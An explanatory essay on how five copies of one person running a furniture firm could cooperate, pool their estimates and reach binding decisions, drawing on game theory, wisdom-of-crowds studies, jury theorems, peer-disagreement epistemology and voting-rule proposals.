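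Expecting others to think as you do can also undermine cooperation. Hofstadter described a game in which each of twenty people can press a button for a certain $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obvious until a player notices that she has a slight doubt. She infers that the others have it too, which makes pressing more sensible, and that they have also noticed this. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought clever people would fall into it fastest. Copies might be especially prone to it, because one copy's doubt is much better evidence of another copy's doubt than one stranger's is of another's.

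### What twins can show

The nearest experiment with people is Segal and Hershberger's *Cooperation and competition between twins* (1999), in which 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged about 11 to 83, played a prisoner's dilemma. According to Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel's *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2014), each twin played 100 rounds and knew that the other player was their twin. Segal and Hershberger found that whether a pair was identical or fraternal was associated with how often and how steadily they cooperated, which supported their hypothesis that closer relatives would cooperate more.

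Intelligence mattered as well as genetic likeness. Pairs with a higher average IQ cooperated jointly more often, with a correlation of 0.31, and defected jointly less often. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found a similar link between test scores and cooperation among students who played ten rounds with an anonymous partner. Those students chose to cooperate 40 per cent of the time, and both partners cooperated in 22 per cent of rounds. If cooperation in long games depends partly on ability, all five Anas would be as good at it as Ana was, and no pair would include a cleverer partner who could restore cooperation when it failed.

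Twins are a poor substitute for copies, and it isn't clear whether they would cooperate more or less than copies would. Identical twins share their genes but not their memories, so copies would be far more alike. But twins have usually had decades to learn each other's grudges and work out how to take turns. New copies would have no experience of dealing with each other, and may find it strange to argue with someone who has their own face. Twins who play a hundred rounds against each other can also retaliate during the game, and they will see each other afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence of what two copies would do in a single game in separate rooms.

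The experiment also can't fully separate likeness from affection, since identical twins tend to be closer than fraternal ones. The psychologist Nancy Segal has studied twins who grew up apart, and identical pairs formed closer ties after meeting than fraternal pairs did, according to *The Science of Twins and the Human Fascination With Them*, published by Human Bridges. She thinks this is probably because they notice how alike they are. If so, copies might warm to each other quickly even before they have spent time together as separate people.

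### Repetition, reputation and contracts

Most of the Anas' dealings would be repeated, which makes cooperation much easier to defend. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and each copy cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. If both always cooperate, each copy can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*) days. A copy who defects gets 5 days at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well once *d* reaches one half, even for a purely selfish causal reasoner. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) thinks that causal theorists are right about a single game, but that players should cooperate when the game repeats indefinitely.

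Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, permanent defection on both sides is also stable, because neither player gains by being the only one to stop. The threat of punishment also weakens when players know their interaction will soon end. A copy who expects the others to reset her at noon has little reason to fear retaliation in the afternoon. An arrangement that relies on many short-lived copies therefore loses much of the protection that repetition gives colleagues who expect to work together for years.

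Each copy's conduct would affect the others' reputations. If copy one secretly takes a customer's deposit, her colleagues and the firm's customers will wonder whether every Ana would do the same, since whatever made her do it was probably in the saved state. The copies would therefore have a strong reason to watch one another, and an honest copy could lose her good name through something she neither did nor knew about.

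Contracts work more directly. In the holiday game, a penalty of more than two days for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other copy did. The best time to agree on a contract is before branching, when the original doesn't yet stand to gain from favouring any particular copy. Robin Hanson, who regards such dilemmas as a small part of economic failure, relies heavily on such contracts. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, he suggests that before a copy is made, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live. He thinks this would take much less selection for compliant people than Shulman's devoted superorganisms would. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and extending those rights to one's own copies would take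 little more effort.

Shulman's superorganism could do without courts because its members would already want to do what a court would order. Hanson replies that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, and that keeping values matched takes a lot of resources. His argument is stronger for Ana's everyday disputes, since a contract can settle who designs the next chair without changing what anyone wants. Contracts are weaker when the penalty can't outweigh the temptation to break them. A fine wouldn't persuade copy three to accept deletion, so somebody would have to delete her against her will, and all five would have to trust that person.

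Although Ana signed nothing before the scan, her five copies could sign a contract as soon as they woke, but it would cover only conduct that somebody can check. For example, an outsider could confirm that copy two had sent the invoices, but nobody could easily confirm that the only copy who met the hotel's buyer had described him honestly.

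## Whether several copies judge better than one

Copies who deal honestly with each other can still all be wrong. Before the five Anas decide on the hotel's order for four hundred chairs, they need to know how long the work will take, and each can estimate it. Whether their average would be much better than one Ana's guess depends on how often they make the same mistake.

### Why averaging helps and what limits it

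*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) examines whether the average of one person's repeated guesses can be close to the truth, as the average of a crowd's guesses can. It opens with a 1906 livestock show where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once a butcher had dressed it. Francis Galton collected 800 tickets and found that the mean guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

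The mean did well because high guesses cancelled out low ones. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain the effect by whether two guesses fall on the same side of the truth. Suppose the chairs will take 300 days. If copy one guesses 270 and copy two guesses 240, they are off by 30 and 60 days. Their average, 255, is off by 45, which is no better than picking one of them at random. If copy two had guessed 360, she would still have been off by 60, but the average would have been 315, only 15 days out. But Ana underestimates long jobs, so her copies' guesses will mostly fall on the same side.

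Correlated error is the tendency of several judges to be wrong in the same direction on the same question. Its effect on the average of their judgements can be worked out in four steps.

1. Each judge's estimate is the truth plus an error. Over many questions the errors average zero, and their variance (the average squared error) is *v* for every judge.
2. The errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. At 0, one judge's error gives no clue to the other's, and at 1 the two errors are identical. The covariance of the two errors is *rv*.
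3. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is the *n* variances plus the covariances, with each pair counted twice. That comes to *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*.
4. The mean is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *n*². This simplifies to *v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding judges shrinks only the part that contains *n*. The rest, *rv*, is the same however many judges there are. The table assumes that *r* is 0.6 for copies of Ana. The typical error in the last column is the square root of the variance.

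| Who makes the estimate | Error variance of the average | Typical error, as a share of one Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| One Ana | *v* | 100% |
| Five Anas | 0.68*v* | 82% |
| An endless supply of Anas | 0.6*v* | 77% |
| Two independent strangers, each as good as Ana | 0.5*v* | 71% |

Nobody has measured *r* for copies, since none exist, and whether several copies judge better than a few independent people depends heavily on it. If *r* is above one half, two independent judges as good as Ana have a lower error variance than any number of Anas. If *r* were only 0.2, five Anas would have an error variance of 0.36*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for the two independent judges.

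Real strangers are rarely independent either. Two furniture makers who learned from the same books might have errors that correlate at 0.2, in which case their average has a variance of 0.6*v*, no better than the average of an unlimited number of copies of Ana. Strangers might also be worse than Ana at this kind of estimate, but two independent strangers could each have an error variance a third larger than hers and still beat all five copies.

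The Anas would do better still if they combined their estimates with an independent outsider's. Averaging all six estimates equally lowers the variance from 0.68*v* to 0.5*v*. Averaging their own five first and then giving the outsider half the weight lowers it to 0.42*v*. The equal average does worse because it gives too much weight to five people who mostly repeat each other.

The derivation leaves out any bias that doesn't average to zero. If Ana is always twenty days too optimistic, averaging won't help, though the copies could add twenty days once they noticed the bias.

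### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the basic theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hotel will pay on time. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If five independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

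The Anas wouldn't be independent even if they voted secretly from separate rooms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, votes that don't influence each other can still be correlated because they have common causes. Voters may have read the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same heat, and copies would also have a whole life in common.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when copies think alike. On 60 per cent of questions, all the copies of Ana reason the same way and give the same answer. On the rest they judge independently. Each copy is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of question. A majority of five copies is then right about 75 per cent of the time, while a majority of three independent strangers, each as accurate as Ana, would be right 78 per cent of the time. Adding more copies could not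 raise accuracy above 82 per cent, because they would still all give the same answer on 60 per cent of questions.

Other models of dependent votes give more hopeful results. Krishna Ladha (1992) studied votes that cluster because a lack of free speech leaves people following a few dominant schools of thought. Dietrich and List (2004) write in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that models of this kind keep Condorcet's result as long as the votes aren't too highly correlated, though a group needs more members to get near certainty. But Kaniovski (2008) found that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a small jury can make it worse up to a certain size before it starts to help.

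In Dietrich and List's model, the evidence limits how accurate any jury can be. Condorcet's theorem treats jurors as if each had looked at the world separately, but in a courtroom the facts produce one body of evidence, which all the jurors judge. In the model, each juror is more likely than not to read that evidence as an ideal observer would, and their misreadings are independent. In a large enough jury the misreadings cancel out, so the majority almost certainly reaches the ideal reading. But the ideal reading can be false, for example if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually less than one.

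The Anas are in this position if they all study the same hotel accounts. If such accounts would mislead even a perfect reader one time in ten, the Anas can't be right more than nine times in ten, however many there are. They would probably fall well short of that, because they are likely to make the same mistakes in reading the evidence, whereas Dietrich and List let the jurors make different ones. If Ana tends to take a friendly letter for a firm commitment, all five copies will misread the hotel's letter.

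Voting can also make a weakness worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who is right about most questions may be wrong about most questions of a particular kind. Ana might be right 70 per cent of the time overall but only 30 per cent of the time about whether a long job will finish by the agreed date. Five independent voters with that weakness would reach the right answer only 16 per cent of the time. Five Anas would reach it about 24 per cent of the time, because they often think alike, but the firm would still be better off asking one of them.

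A better way of combining the council's predictions can't correct an error that every copy shares. *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods*, the 2016 forum post about copies making predictions, suggests several methods, from one vote each to a prediction market, but they will all give the same wrong answer if all five predictions are wrong in the same way.

### Asking one person twice

A person's own second guess is the closest thing to a copy's second opinion that anyone has studied. Averaging it with the first guess usually improves accuracy. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) describe the benefit as similar to that of averaging different people's guesses, but smaller.

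In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked some participants for a second guess immediately, and asked others for one three weeks later. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and averaging in a delayed one helped about a third as much. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that the delay helped because people had partly forgotten their first answer and the reasoning behind it. However, a later preregistered replication did not find that delay made a difference.

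In a 2009 experiment, Herzog and Hertwig tried to get a more independent second guess without a delay. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth centuries. About half the students later simply gave a second date for each event. The others saw their first answer again, had to assume it was wrong, thought of reasons why, and then guessed again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 0.3 per cent for the students who simply guessed again and by 4.1 per cent for those who had thought of reasons they might be wrong. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1 per cent.

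The figures matched how often two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date. That happened for 7.9 per cent of simple second guesses, 13.6 per cent of guesses that students made after arguing against themselves, and 17.6 per cent of guesses from two different students. But about a quarter of the students who argued against themselves ended up less accurate.

Critics have disputed how much the instruction added. Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median improvement over the forty dates, so a student who repeated most of her first answers would score zero even if her few changes were good. On measures without this problem, the critics found no difference between the two groups. The more basic finding of a gain from averaging one person's estimates is safer, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight papers that support it.

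The largest study by far, by van Dolder and van den Assem, used three competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass, and the closest guess won a share of €100,000. There were about 1.2 million guesses, and many people entered more than once. The errors were lopsided, with a few enormous overestimates, so the researchers worked with the logarithms of the guesses.

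The average of ten guesses from one person was about as accurate as the average of guesses from 1.6 to 2 different people. Even an endless series of guesses from one person would match only about 1.6 to 2.1 people, and some of that benefit came from players learning as they went. When the researchers shuffled the order of the guesses to remove the learning, the limit fell to about 1.5 people.

These results give rough values of *r*. The average of an endless series of guesses from one person has an error variance of *rv*, and the average of single guesses from *T* independent people has a variance of *v*/*T*, so the two are equally accurate when *r* is 1/*T*. The shuffled results give an *r* of roughly 0.64 to 0.68. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once, but about 0.5 when they waited several weeks between them. For very long gaps,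 van Dolder and van den Assem's estimates imply an *r* between about 0.50 and 0.57. But players chose when to guess, so those who came back a month later may have differed from those who filled in several entries at once.

These values of *r* exclude any error that everybody made. In 2015 the players' typical guess, measured by the geometric mean, was 86 per cent too high, and averaging the guesses of 162,275 people did not reduce that error.

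An assumed *r* of 0.6 for copies is therefore plausible, but copies differ from a person guessing twice in ways that could make the true value lower or higher. A person may stick to her first guess because she remembers it. Copies who branched before anyone asked the question have no first guess to remember, which should make their answers more varied. But a person who returns after a month has had a month of other experiences, while copies on their first morning have nearly everything in common, including how well they slept. If the emulation contains no random element and two copies receive exactly the same inputs, they will give the same answer, so *r* is 1 and the second copy adds nothing.

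### Sending copies to find out different things

The players in the casino all looked at the same glass. A player's second guess could average out errors from a passing mood or a slip in multiplication, but it added no new information. Copies can go and look at different things, which matters more than their number.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana's error variance *v* has three parts: 0.3*v* from her lasting habits of judgement, 0.5*v* from the evidence she has seen, and 0.2*v* from passing noise. If five copies of her study the same file, only the noise averages out, and their mean has an error variance of 0.84*v*. If each studies a separate and equally good source, the evidence errors average out too, and the variance falls to 0.44*v*. The mean of two strangers with unrelated habits who both read the same file would have a variance of 0.75*v*. So five copies with different evidence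 can be more accurate than two strangers who share theirs, even though the strangers would be more accurate if everybody read the same file.

The Anas shouldn't only average their conclusions, because doing so can throw away much of what they found. Suppose all five start out thinking the hotel is equally likely to pay its bills on time or late. Each then talks to a different firm, such as the hotel's linen supplier or its builder, and hears something that is twice as likely to be true of a prompt payer as of a late one. Alone, each would now put the chance of prompt payment at two in three, so their average is also two in three. But if the five findings are independent, each one doubles the odds, taking them from even to 32 to 1, or a chance of about 97 per cent.

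Copies would be unusually well placed to combine evidence like this. They start with the same opinion, and when copy one calls the linen supplier "fairly happy", the others know how pleased someone has to sound before Ana uses that phrase. Strangers would need time to learn that about each other.

The five findings may be less independent than they look. If every firm is repeating the same story from a trade magazine, the Anas have one piece of evidence and should double the odds only once. The Anas would also tend to ask the same questions Ana would. If Ana wouldn't think to check when the hotel's lease runs out, all five investigations may miss it. The same habits could give the copies shared blind spots when they choose staff. An outsider who suggests one question they hadn't thought of may help more than another copy who investigates the usual ones thoroughly.

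### What to conclude when another copy disagrees

Philosophers have written about how people should respond when someone as capable and well informed as they are disagrees with them. In David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends each work out in their heads each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally reliable at this in the past, and neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right. But if one had said $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably conclude that the friend had made a mistake.

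Adam Elga defends a general form of this advice, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). When copy two finds that copy four disagrees with her, she should ask how likely she would have thought she was to be right if, before considering the question, she had known the circumstances of the dispute. If she would have said fifty-fifty, she should now think they are equally likely to be right. Otherwise, Elga argues, she could side with herself in one dispute after another, count each as a time she was "right", and conclude, without any outside check, that she was the better judge.

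Thomas Kelly argued against this sort of view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). If copy two has weighed the evidence correctly and copy four hasn't, the evidence still supports copy two's answer, and she has a good reason to keep it. But copy four feels just as sure that the evidence supports hers. Elga's advice looks safer for copies who have the same skills and can't tell from the inside which of them made the mistake.

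The earlier model of voting can be used to estimate how much copy two should change her confidence when she learns copy four's answer. She is right 70 per cent of the time, and on 60 per cent of questions she and copy four are bound to give the same answer. When they agree, her chance of being right rises by only four percentage points, to 74 per cent. Agreement with an independent stranger of the same ability would raise it to 84 per cent. When copies disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and if nothing favours either of them, each should lower her confidence by twenty points, to 50 per cent. In the model, copies disagree on about 17 per cent of questions, compared with 42 per cent for strangers.

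Part of the drop may come from forcing opinions into a yes or a no. If three Anas think the hotel order is slightly better than an even bet and two think it is slightly worse, the vote splits three to two, though all five hold almost the same view. They should compare probability estimates before they worry about the split. If one copy says 90 per cent and another says 10, they have a real disagreement to explain.

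Copies two and four may disagree because one of them made a random error, such as missing a line in the accounts or doing a sum badly, so they should both work through the problem again separately. If they still disagree, they can swap notes. Copy four may know something that copy two doesn't. Once copy two learns it, she should change her mind because of the new fact, and she doesn't need to count copy four's opinion as a further reason.

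If the copies have the same information, have checked their work and still disagree, they have probably diverged. They may have learned to read the same evidence differently, or one may stand to gain from the order. A copy who expects to design the hotel's chairs has a reason to hope the job is quick, and that hope could affect her estimate without her noticing.

Elga thought that people with very different outlooks often have no reason to treat each other as equals. In his example, two people who disagree about abortion also disagree about many related questions, so each already thinks the other has poor judgement in that area. The Anas could hardly think this of each other in their first week, when they would agree about nearly everything else. After several years they might, and it would then be harder to tell a better-informed colleague from one whose judgement had got worse.

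The Ana who has spent those years chasing unpaid invoices may think the hotel is far more likely to pay late than the others do. They shouldn't automatically meet her halfway or dismiss her as bitter. She has seen hundreds of accounts that they haven't, though most reached her because somebody had already failed to pay. The others can ask her to predict which of the firm's current customers will pay late, then wait a few months and count how often she was right.

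## How a council of copies could reach binding decisions

Testing the invoice-chasing Ana's forecasts would take months, but the hotel wants an answer this week. The five Anas need a rule for turning their opinions into one decision, and they need to know which of them can commit the firm to it.

### Rules for deciding

DataPacRat listed five rules in *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods*, and someone who replied added a sixth. DataPacRat wanted accurate predictions, so some of the rules are better suited to forecasting than to making decisions.

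In his "strict hierarchy", a newer copy can advise the one she branched from, but the older copy makes the final decision. This is quick, and the decisions will probably be consistent because they all come from one mind. But none of the five Anas is senior, so they would have to draw lots for the top place. The winner would be no wiser than the other four, and if she ignored them, the firm would get only one Ana's judgement while paying for five.

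Giving each copy one vote suits five people who own a firm in equal shares, and it requires no leader or record of past success. But the copies in a majority may all be making the same mistake for the same reason, and anyone who can make copies has an incentive to add voters.

The council could also allocate votes by subjective time, giving a copy that runs twice as fast as the others twice as many votes. *Ideas wanted*, a forum thread Stuart Armstrong started about what would become of democracy if people could copy themselves, includes an argument for this. A copy running at ten times normal speed would experience a government's four years in office as forty, so perhaps she should have more say in choosing it. Someone replied that if emulations can buy speed, this roughly means "more power to rich people". Running one Ana at ten times normal speed would cost about as much as running ten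 Anas, and would give her ten votes to the other four's four. She would have had longer to think, but all ten votes would still reflect one person's thinking. She would also have had the most time to drift away from the original.

In DataPacRat's prediction market, copies bet against each other in an internal currency. Suppose a ticket pays 100 tokens if the hotel settles its first bill on time, and tickets are selling for 60. Copy one has spoken to the hotel's linen supplier and puts the chance at 80 per cent, so she expects to gain 20 tokens on each ticket she buys. Her buying raises the price, and the others learn from the higher price without calling a meeting. Copying herself would also do little to help a trader rig the market, because it wouldn't give her more tokens to bet.

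But people trade only when they disagree, and copies who have all read the same file will put nearly the same value on a ticket. A bet also needs an outcome that somebody can check. If the Anas turn the hotel down, nobody will find out whether the chairs would have been late. And as a participant in *Ideas wanted* observed, even if markets forecast the effects of each policy, people would still have to vote on which effects they preferred.

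DataPacRat took the "human swarm" from the entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg, whose company Unanimous AI gets people to answer a question together in real time. Each participant pulls at a marker on a shared screen, sees where it is going, and adjusts their pull until it settles. This can show how strongly people feel and bring a group to an answer that most of them can accept. Copies would tend to start out pulling the same way for the same reasons, so their quick agreement would mean little. Any who started with a different view might give it up as soon as they saw the marker move. A fast copy could also make several adjustments before a slow one had made her first.

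The reply to DataPacRat proposes weighting each copy's prediction by her past or expected accuracy, with different weights for different kinds of task. Suppose copy one is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a customer will pay, and the other four are each right 60 per cent of the time. The odds that the hotel will pay start even, then copy one predicts that it will and the other four predict that it won't. Copy one's prediction is 9 to 1 evidence for payment. Each of the other predictions is 3 to 2 evidence against it, and together they are only about 5 to 1 evidence against it, even if the four copies' errors are independent. The council should follow copy one, and should do so more confidently if the others tend to be wrong together.

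These weights are hard to set fairly. All five Anas have the same record on the first Monday, but luck will soon make their records differ. If five equally good copies, each right 70 per cent of the time, each make 20 forecasts on different questions, the best record will typically beat the worst by 20 to 25 percentage points. Somebody also has to decide whether the hotel's order is mainly a question about payment, which is copy one's subject, or about time in the workshop, which may be copy two's. Whoever makes that choice may settle the result. Copy one's skill at predicting who will pay also doesn't justify giving her a larger say in whether the firm should grow.

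### Winning a vote by making voters

Suppose the Anas agree to have one vote each. Copy five wants to sell the firm's building and rent a cheaper one, and the other four oppose this. The night before the vote, she has the operator start four more copies from her current state. They all remember concluding that the building should be sold, and the motion passes by five votes to four. In a council of *n* copies, a minority of *m* can get a majority by adding *n* − 2*m* + 1 supporters.

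Copy five has to make the new copies from her own recent state, because copies started from Ana's original saved state would know nothing of the dispute and might side with the other four. The trick is also less reliable when the vote is about a personal benefit. If the council were choosing who designs the museum's chair, each of the four new copies would want the job for herself rather than for copy five.

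Her opponents could copy themselves in return, until one side ran out of money for hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) foresee the same contest in national politics. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves exactly, countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest, for example, making the creator share her voting power with her copies.

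A participant in Armstrong's thread worked out the same idea in more detail. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and whenever someone makes a copy, she and the copy split her voting power. Copy five and her four new copies would then each have a fifth of a vote, and together they would lose by four votes to one. The total number of votes never grows, so as long as new copies agree with their makers, the balance changes only when somebody changes her mind.

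This stops vote capture, but it can be unfair to copies who have been apart for years. Suppose everyone asks copy one to make nine more of herself to handle paperwork. The ten share one vote, while copy two, who has not branched, keeps a whole one. Ten years later, the ten Anas may disagree about nearly everything and still have only a tenth of a vote each. Copy one might well refuse to branch for this reason, even though the firm needs the help. The council would also have to decide what happens to a deleted copy's fraction. If it goes back to the copies most closely related to her, they gain power from her death.

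Shareholders already divide votes in much this way. Plurality, an online book about technology and democracy, cites one vote per share as a common example of weighted voting. If each share in Ana's firm carried one vote, copy five could give her new copies some of her shares, but branching wouldn't create more votes.

Another suggestion in *Ideas wanted* was to give new copies a vote only after a moderate period, once they had diverged from their makers. This would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. Someone compared it to the rule for children, who can learn their parents' values but can't vote for 18 years. Critics replied that people could design copies not to diverge, and that a test requiring some percentage of divergence would be easy to cheat.

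The Anas probably couldn't redesign themselves, but copy five could get round a waiting period in other ways. If it were a year of subjective time, she could run her copies fast enough to have them ready the same day, so the council would have to count calendar time. Even then, she could make the copies a year before she needed them. Some might change their minds about the building during that year, but she might expect most of them not to. A waiting period therefore protects the council more against copies made at short notice than against copies planned in advance, and it denies a vote to any copy that doesn't exist long enough to complete it.

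Another forum proposal was to give a vote less weight the more the voter resembles other voters. The reply was that people who wanted extra votes would randomly change their copies' unimportant traits, such as their favourite colour, without changing their politics. The rule would also fail in a council of Anas because all the members resemble each other.

One participant in Armstrong's thread wanted to replace elected leaders with a composite emulation built from everyone's memories, with duplicates removed. Someone who copied herself a hundred times would gain little, because her copies would contribute nearly the same memories. Combining memories this way may never be possible, but a council could achieve something similar by listing each separate fact or reason once, however many copies put it forward. Copy five's new copies would then add nothing to the list, because they know only what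 she knows. The council would still have to vote after making the list.

A council could instead control the making of copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them, even if those copies matter morally as much as anyone else. One objection in *Ideas wanted* was that strict licensing would create a large illegal population of copies, and that the state would either deny them votes or brutally suppress them. That danger seems much smaller in a firm where five people know each other and share one operator. The Anas could forbid the operator to start a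 copy without the whole council's consent, though they would then depend on the operator.

Some of these remedies are meant for states and would not solve the council's own problem. One forum writer proposes giving each person a single vote at birth, which all her later copies would decide together how to cast. This would prevent anyone from winning a national election by copying herself, but the Anas would still need a rule for agreeing on their one vote.

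### When the majority contradicts itself

A fixed group of honest voters can also reach logically inconsistent decisions. Suppose three of the Anas, after some years of separate work, are considering Ben for a job as a joiner. They agree that they should hire him if and only if he is both skilled and honest.

| | Is Ben skilled? | Is Ben honest? | Should the firm hire him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy one** | yes | yes | yes |
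| **Copy two** | yes | no | no |
| **Copy three** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

The council's answers are inconsistent even though each Ana's are consistent. It votes two to one that Ben is skilled, two to one that he is honest, and two to one to turn him down. If the three had voted on the morning they branched, they would have given identical answers and avoided the problem. Since then, copy two may have seen a gap in Ben's account of his last job, and copy three may have looked closely at the joints in his work.

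A group can accept every premise of an argument by majority vote and still vote against the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this a discursive dilemma. Their first example, from earlier work by legal scholars, is a court of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. They also describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up some pay to fund a safety measure. Each would support this only if the danger is serious, the measure would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of these claims wins two to one, but all three workers vote against the pay sacrifice because each rejects a different claim.

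A better way of counting views doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, ignore who holds which view, and treat all the questions alike. They prove that no such rule can always give a group a set of judgements that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it. The Anas therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements.

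They could try to bring their views closer together, though they don't all have to agree. A majority will be consistent if an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with whoever stands in the middle. Three Anas who differed only in how strict they were might line up like this. A lenient one would approve of Ben's skill and honesty, a stricter one only of his honesty, and the strictest of neither. The three in the table can't line up, because copy two is strict about honesty and copy three about skill. Specialised work may often make copies diverge in this way.

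They could also give one copy authority to resolve contradictions. List and Pettit suggest limiting this power to cases where the votes conflict and letting members appeal, a much milder arrangement than DataPacRat's hierarchy. Or they could accept only judgements with unusually strong support. With three connected questions, requiring more than two-thirds support guarantees that the council won't contradict itself, but in a group of three it requires unanimity. The council would then reach no view about Ben, and he wouldn't get the job.

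The remaining choice is which questions to vote on. The Anas hire Ben if they vote separately on his skill and honesty, but not if they vote directly on whether to hire him. Suppose each copy has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each quality, and all their errors are independent. If Ben is both skilled and honest, they hire him 61 per cent of the time by voting on the two qualities and 49 per cent of the time by voting directly on hiring. If he is skilled but dishonest, they hire him 17 per cent of the time by voting on the qualities, compared with 11 per cent by voting directly. The Anas might reasonably vote on the qualities when good joiners are scarce and directly on hiring when the job involves handling cash. They should choose the method before they meet Ben, since afterwards each of them will know which one gives the result she wants.

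### A hundred chief executives

A council with a good voting rule could still make incompatible commitments if each copy could bind it alone. Karnofsky imagined a Duplicator, a machine that makes instant copies of people, and his readers argued about whether a company would gain from copying its chief executive. One reader said that people compete for the time of Google's chief executive because he is in charge, so a copy in middle management wouldn't help them. Another thought Google could give every copy the same powers, as a website runs many identical servers, any of which can update a customer's card details. Google would then honour a copy's cheque to buy a company as if the original had written it.

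The first reader replied that nobody could run a company with a hundred chief executives. Their memories would diverge from the moment of copying, and copy 42 might overrule copy 35 because he didn't know what copy 35 had decided.

Copies can make conflicting commitments even when they don't disagree. Suppose Ana's firm can borrow enough for one large timber order. At ten o'clock copy one accepts the hotel's order for chairs. Ten minutes later copy four, who hasn't heard about it, accepts a school's order for three hundred desks. Each decision was sensible, and each copy would have made the other's decision in her place, but together they may have bankrupted the firm because it can't borrow enough to buy timber for both orders.

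Five copies could report every decision to each other, but a hundred could not. If a hundred copies of a chief executive each made 20 decisions a day, reading all 2,000 reports at a minute each would take every copy more than 33 hours. The copies could run faster to fit this in, but most of what the company paid to run them would then go towards reading.

Servers can share the same powers because they all check and update one database. The Anas could do the same by keeping a register of the firm's credit, timber and bench hours, and reserving what an order needs before they sign it. Copy four would then have seen at ten past ten that the credit was gone. But a register won't record everything that matters. If copy one hints to the hotel's buyer that next year's prices will be lower, copy four may contradict her without either of them thinking of it as a decision.

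The reader who proposed equal powers also suggested synchronising the copies or stopping them from learning. He argued that a machine that can copy a mind must be able to read and write what is stored in it, so it could do either. A copy who couldn't learn would keep notes while working on a task and lose them when he moved to the next one. Since none of the copies would change, the company could treat a decision by one as a decision by any of them.

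Synchronising copies is much harder than making them. An operator could overwrite copy four with copy one's current state so that both remembered the hotel's order, but copy four would lose its own memories of the morning. Keeping both sets of memories would require merging the two copies, which is probably impossible.

Freezing the copies so that they stop learning is simpler, but the firm would lose much of what it gains from experience. After a year of dealing with the hotel, a frozen Ana wouldn't remember its buyer and would have only the firm's files to go on. Freezing would make the Anas more consistent about things like refunds, since any of them would probably treat the same complaint the same way, but it wouldn't stop them from spending the same money twice. If the hotel and the school rang at the same moment, two frozen Anas would be even more certain to accept both orders, so the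 firm would still need the register.

### What to settle before branching

The most urgent question is who can sign contracts for the group. In an ordinary partnership under English or American law, any partner can usually bind the firm in the normal course of its business, so if the five Anas were partners, any one of them could usually commit the firm. They could agree privately that only copy one signs contracts, but a hotel that didn't know this might still hold the firm to copy four's signature. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI might share responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what she did years ago. A court that took this view of the Anas might hold all five to a promise made by one.

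The firm would therefore have to tell its customers who can sign, and give them a way to check which Ana they are dealing with. Her face, her voice and any password she knew before the scan can't identify her, because all five copies share them. The signing copy needs a key that she receives after branching and that the firm stores outside her memory, so that if she branches again, the new copy can't sign too. The Anas might let any copy approve small purchases, require two copies for larger ones, and decide in advance which copy keeps the key if its holder branches.

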